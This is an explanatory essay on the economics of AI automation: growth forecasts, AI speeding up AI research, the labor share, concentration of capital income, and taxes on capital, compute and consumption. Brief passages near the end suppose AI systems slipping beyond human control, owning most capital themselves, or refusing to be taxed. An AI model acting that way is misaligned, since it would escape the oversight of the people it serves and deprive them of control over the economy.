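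In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find a milder version of this effect. In their model, some automation of research encourages firms to try more radical inventions. If automation goes further, firms can become so afraid of being overtaken that they switch to small improvements, though these may come often enough for knowledge to keep growing faster. Governments could respond with longer patents or public research, so competition seems less likely than physical limits to hold growth down permanently.

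### Acemoglu's forecast and Nordhaus's tests

Daron Acemoglu's 2025 forecast is far more modest. He combines estimates of which tasks AI can affect with estimates of how much it cuts their cost, and finds small gains in productivity and output over ten years, according to Bazzichi and colleagues. This method multiplies the cost savings by the affected tasks' share of GDP, so a 30 percent saving on tasks worth 5 percent of GDP would raise output by about 1.5 percent in total.

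Acemoglu argues that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI. AI can do harder tasks now than when he made his estimate, so the share of tasks it affects should be larger. Trammell and Korinek note that analyses like his focus on production rather than research. His estimate is a reasonable forecast for an economy in which AI remains a tool for a minority of tasks, but it is not evidence about the effects of full automation.

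Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looks for early signs of a singularity in economic data. In his model, a singularity depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, and his tests suggest that one is not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, describes two of its six tests. If a singularity were near, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be approaching 100 percent, but productivity growth was slowing and capital's share was far below that level. Nordhaus takes the tests to mean that there will be no singularity before 2100.

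The American economy would still fail both tests in late 2026. Productivity growth since 2019 is close to its average since 1947, and labor still receives more than half of output in nonfarm business. But failing the tests is weak evidence about the distant future. In the 40-year example above, the growth rate takes 20 years to double and another ten to double again, so an economist looking for acceleration in the first few years would find almost none.

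### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. If research were about to accelerate explosively, the first signs should appear inside such companies.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own AI development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and it credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview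 published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, so a steady pace could already include a large contribution from it. In slides from 2025, Jones suggests that great inventions such as electricity and the internet may similarly have kept growth in the whole economy from falling below 2 percent. Still, a steady index is weak evidence that AI is making progress accelerate.

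Outside evidence is also mixed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. In METR's pilot experiment, a newer model cut the time people needed by almost half, but only on one narrow task.

A large speed-up would not by itself mean that growth is about to explode. Suppose AI doubles research effort once, after which effort stays constant. Progress is twice as fast at first. If β is one, progress has returned to its old pace by the time the technology is twice as good. Growth explodes only if each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next one requires. The clearest sign would be AI progress that kept accelerating at a laboratory whose staff and compute had stopped growing. No leading laboratory is likely to run that test, because they are all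 buying more chips.

### Does explosive growth require the labor share to vanish?

The labor share can go to zero without explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, this happens whenever compute grows without limit, however slowly. If compute grew 3 percent a year and β were 3, output would grow 4 percent a year, a rate that several countries have reached with ordinary technology.

Explosive growth also does not strictly require the labor share to fall to zero. In the example where machines do 80 percent of tasks in both production and research, output approaches a singularity while people still receive 20 percent of the income from production.

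Trammell and Korinek give another example, in which machines can build machines without people, but consumer goods take both machines and labor. Suppose 30 percent of machines build more machines and the rest help produce consumer goods, and capital receives a third of the income from consumer goods. Labor then receives a constant 58 percent of all income. If the stock of machines grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows 10 percent a year, and that growth accelerates if the machines also get better at building machines.

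Both examples need an elasticity of exactly one, and Trammell and Korinek set theirs aside for that reason. If machines and labor are complements in making consumer goods, labor's share rises but the scarcity of workers limits consumption. If they are substitutes, consumption can grow quickly but labor's share goes to zero. A strong preference for human services could be an exception, because people could spend most of their income on concerts and care even while the output of machine-made goods grew explosively.

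A falling labor share is a poor predictor of explosive growth. A better indicator would be how much human work it takes to add a unit of compute, including the work of designing chips, building data centers and running power plants. If that amount fell close to zero, compute could multiply without being limited by human labor, even if most of the economy still employed people.

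## Who would receive the income that no longer goes to wages?

A fall in the labor share doesn't determine who receives the income that workers lose. Suppose an accounting firm charges its clients $40 for an hour of bookkeeping and pays all of it to the bookkeeper. AI then becomes able to do the same work with compute that costs $4 to supply. Of that $4, $3.50 covers wear on the chips and an ordinary return to their owners, and 50 cents goes to the owners of land and minerals. The other $36 could go to any of several groups:

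| Situation | Price | Compute owners | AI developers | Land and mineral owners | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is plentiful and developers compete | $4 | $3.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $36 |
| Chips are scarce | $20 | $19.50 | $0 | $0.50 | $20 |
| One developer has the only capable model | $36 | $3.50 | $32 | $0.50 | $4 |
| Sites with enough power are scarce | $20 | $3.50 | $0 | $16.50 | $20 |

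For clients to benefit, the accounting firm must also have competitors. Without competitors, it could keep charging $40, and its owners would receive the amounts in the last column.

### What decides the split

High rents on chips attract investors, who keep adding chips until an additional chip earns no more than other capital. Compute owners therefore receive extra income only while something, such as a shortage of memory, limits new supply. A developer's markup lasts until rivals match its model, although some markup has to remain to pay for training. Landowners' gains can last indefinitely because the supply of land is fixed.

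The developers of past technologies kept little of the value those technologies created. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railroads went to people who could now ship goods cheaply, not to the railroads' owners or engineers.

Competition among AI developers protects their customers, but it doesn't preserve the labor share. Under full automation, the clients would spend their $36 on other things that machines make, so the money would go to owners of capital anyway. Even if each chip earned only an ordinary return, the owners of enough chips could receive most of the economy's income. Lower prices help people in proportion to what they spend, so a bookkeeper who has lost her only income would gain little from them.

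Some of the income chip owners receive only offsets their chips' loss of value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the usual AI chips, lose 30 percent of their value a year. At that rate, an owner who rents out a $10,000 chip for $3,500 over a year loses $3,000 of the chip's value and is left with $500.

### Who owns capital today

The richest 1 percent of American households hold 32.5 percent of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the bottom half holds 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains. Since 2019, wealth has more than doubled for the top 0.1 percent and has grown 68 percent for the rest of the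 top 1 percent (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026).

Stock ownership is more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The top tenth of households own 88 percent of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance (2026) in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent owned 54 percent of publicly traded stock in 2023, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent 6 percent, and the bottom half 1 percent.

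As a rough calculation, suppose all capital income follows that breakdown and everyone earns the same wage:

| Labor share | Income of the top 1% | Income of the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% of the total | 30% of the total |
| 30% | 38% | 16% |
| 10% | 49% | 6% |
| 0% | 54% | 1% |

Assuming equal wages overstates the bottom half's share of income, while assuming that all capital is distributed like stock understates it, because housing is spread more evenly than stock. The table also shows shares of income rather than living standards. If output tripled while the labor share fell from 60 to 30 percent, the bottom half's income would still rise by about 55 percent.

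Trammell and Patel doubt that owning a home would help much. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and most of its value is not in the land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

### Why inequality could keep growing

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end the self-correction that has limited capital income, because additional machines would no longer need workers. People who saved more or invested better could then grow richer relative to others every year.

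Suppose one family earns 10 percent a year on its capital and saves nine tenths of that income, while another earns 8 percent and saves half. The first fortune grows 9 percent a year and the second 4 percent, so the ratio of the first to the second doubles about every 15 years.

Rich people tend to save a larger part of their income, and they can afford better advice and riskier investments. They can also buy into companies that don't sell shares to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today, by Trammell and Patel's figures. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that only large investors have the means to assess. If AI start-ups grow fastest while they are still private, most savers will miss that growth.

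Wages also let people without capital acquire some. Young people save part of their pay, and poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines for workers who were previously much less productive. Under full automation, neither route would work. Children's wealth would depend on what their parents passed on, and a country's relative income would depend on the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some poor countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

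### Which premises carry the argument?

Brian Albrecht, who writes the newsletter Economic Forces, replies that unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, labor's share goes to zero only if investors keep adding capital forever. They will do that only if the return always covers the capital's loss of value plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers want for putting off spending. He thinks fast progress makes this harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, each investment has to earn 33 percent a year.

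Obsolescence limits accumulation less than this suggests. Suppose a $10,000 chip loses $3,000 of its value because a new chip with the same performance costs $7,000. The old chip still does the same work, and $10,000 now buys over 40 percent more computing. To return 33 percent, the new chip must earn $2,310 a year instead of $3,300, so the rent needed to justify another unit of compute has fallen too. Physical wear and scarce land are more serious obstacles to endless accumulation.

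The labor share doesn't have to fall to zero for inequality to rise. In the calculation above, the bottom half loses almost half its share of income when the labor share falls to 30 percent. That result depends only on who owns capital and how far the labor share falls. For inequality to then grow without end, some families would also have to save or earn more than others for generations. One extravagant heir can stop a family's wealth from growing, although Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent heirs from spending the money quickly.

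The premise about private markets seems the easiest to change. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could make it cheaper for companies to sell shares to the public, or let banks invest ordinary people's savings in private firms. They add that AI might make private companies easier for small investors to value.

Trammell and Patel also assume that today's property rights survive. In *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, betterthanrandom quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine such capable AI still under human control and 2025's property laws. The essay predicts that voters would force redistribution, or revolt, long before a few owners had everything. Trammell and Patel describe what would happen without redistribution, so this prediction doesn't really contradict their economics. A commenter on *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that AI systems may instead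 end up owning most capital themselves, because they will know more than people about new investments.

### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do.

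The tax would have to be global because capital can move. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take less than a year. A country that refused to join could also grow so fast that the others could not punish it.

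Albrecht objects that even a global tax would fall on workers, because savers can avoid it by saving less. If they insist on a 4 percent return after tax, investment shrinks until capital earns enough before tax to provide it. Firms then have to pay more for each machine, which leaves less for wages. For a small tax in a competitive economy, total wages would eventually fall by about as much as the tax raised, so giving workers the revenue would only return what they had lost.

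This objection is strong while people and machines still work together and capital earns only what savers require. It is much weaker in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe. If machines don't need workers and each earns 15 percent no matter how many there are, their owners can't pass the tax on. A one-third tax cuts their return to 10 percent, which still makes saving worthwhile, but it also slows growth. In the simplest model of such an economy, capital grows at the after-tax return minus the 4 percent that savers want for waiting, so growth falls from 11 to 6 percent a year. After 15 years, output is half what it would have been without the tax. Trammell and Patel accept this loss, which they expect to be much larger than the loss from taxing capital today.

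A tax on markups or land rents avoids most of this problem because it doesn't reduce the incentive to build the next data center. But a government has to distinguish markups from the returns on risky investments that succeeded. Taxes on land and other natural resources also can't raise more than the roughly 5 percent of income that goes to the owners of those resources.

### Replacing taxes on wages

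Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages. The blogger djarid puts taxes linked to employment at roughly three quarters of American federal revenue and over 42 percent of British tax receipts. The American figure is approximate because income tax also falls on dividends and interest.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise. Let λ be the labor share and ε the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises 1 percent. With the capital stock fixed,

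highest possible revenue / output = λ / (1 + ελ)

If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and below 10 percent when it is 10 percent. American taxes at all levels of government come to about 25 percent of GDP. At a labor share of 30 percent, a wage tax could barely raise that much, and only at a rate of about 83 percent. If output grew enough, a wage tax could still raise as many dollars as before, but people displaced from work would probably need more public support.

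Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption. With a 25 percent tax on spending, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages or from a fortune, and whether its owner spends it now or in ten years. The tax therefore reaches existing wealth without discouraging saving. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Trammell and Patel acknowledge the tax's advantage in a later addition to their essay, but object that capital itself, and the power that comes with it, would still become concentrated. A consumption tax also collects little from owners who reinvest almost everything.

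If AI systems or a few such owners reinvested most of the economy's output, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their basic model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the capital each year, which is the rate at which people discount the future. The figure rises to about 11 percent if people care more about evening out consumption over time and AI capital grows 20 percent a year before tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. Where people remain in control, he sees a stronger case for capital taxes than standard theory implies, because such taxes can make an unequal economy seem legitimate.

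A tax on compute would raise the cost of everything that firms make with AI and discourage them from building data centers, although it looks like the most direct way to tax AI. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services that consumers buy and exempt those that businesses use. While labor still matters, they see one argument for also taxing machines that replace workers, which is that the tax can encourage inventors to make workers more productive instead. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the case for funding a universal income with a compute tax relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

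Governments could also own part of the AI industry through a public investment fund. Korinek and Lockwood value this as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little but wage taxes still provide revenue, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should pay more as revenue from wage taxes shrinks. However, a fund that buys shares at market prices has already paid for the profits investors expect, so it comes out ahead only if AI companies earn more than that. Giving every citizen shares, known as universal basic capital, has the same problem if the state has to buy them. Companies could instead promise to share exceptional profits, but Korinek and Lockwood describe these "windfall clauses" as voluntary, so governments couldn't count on the money.

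In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. Weinzierl doubts that a universal income would be enough to help societies cope with mass displacement. He would rather subsidize work, including personally meaningful work that pays little today. In earlier research that Korinek and Lockwood cite, Korinek and Juelfs find that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to work, such as social ties or daily structure. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the same money whether or not they work.
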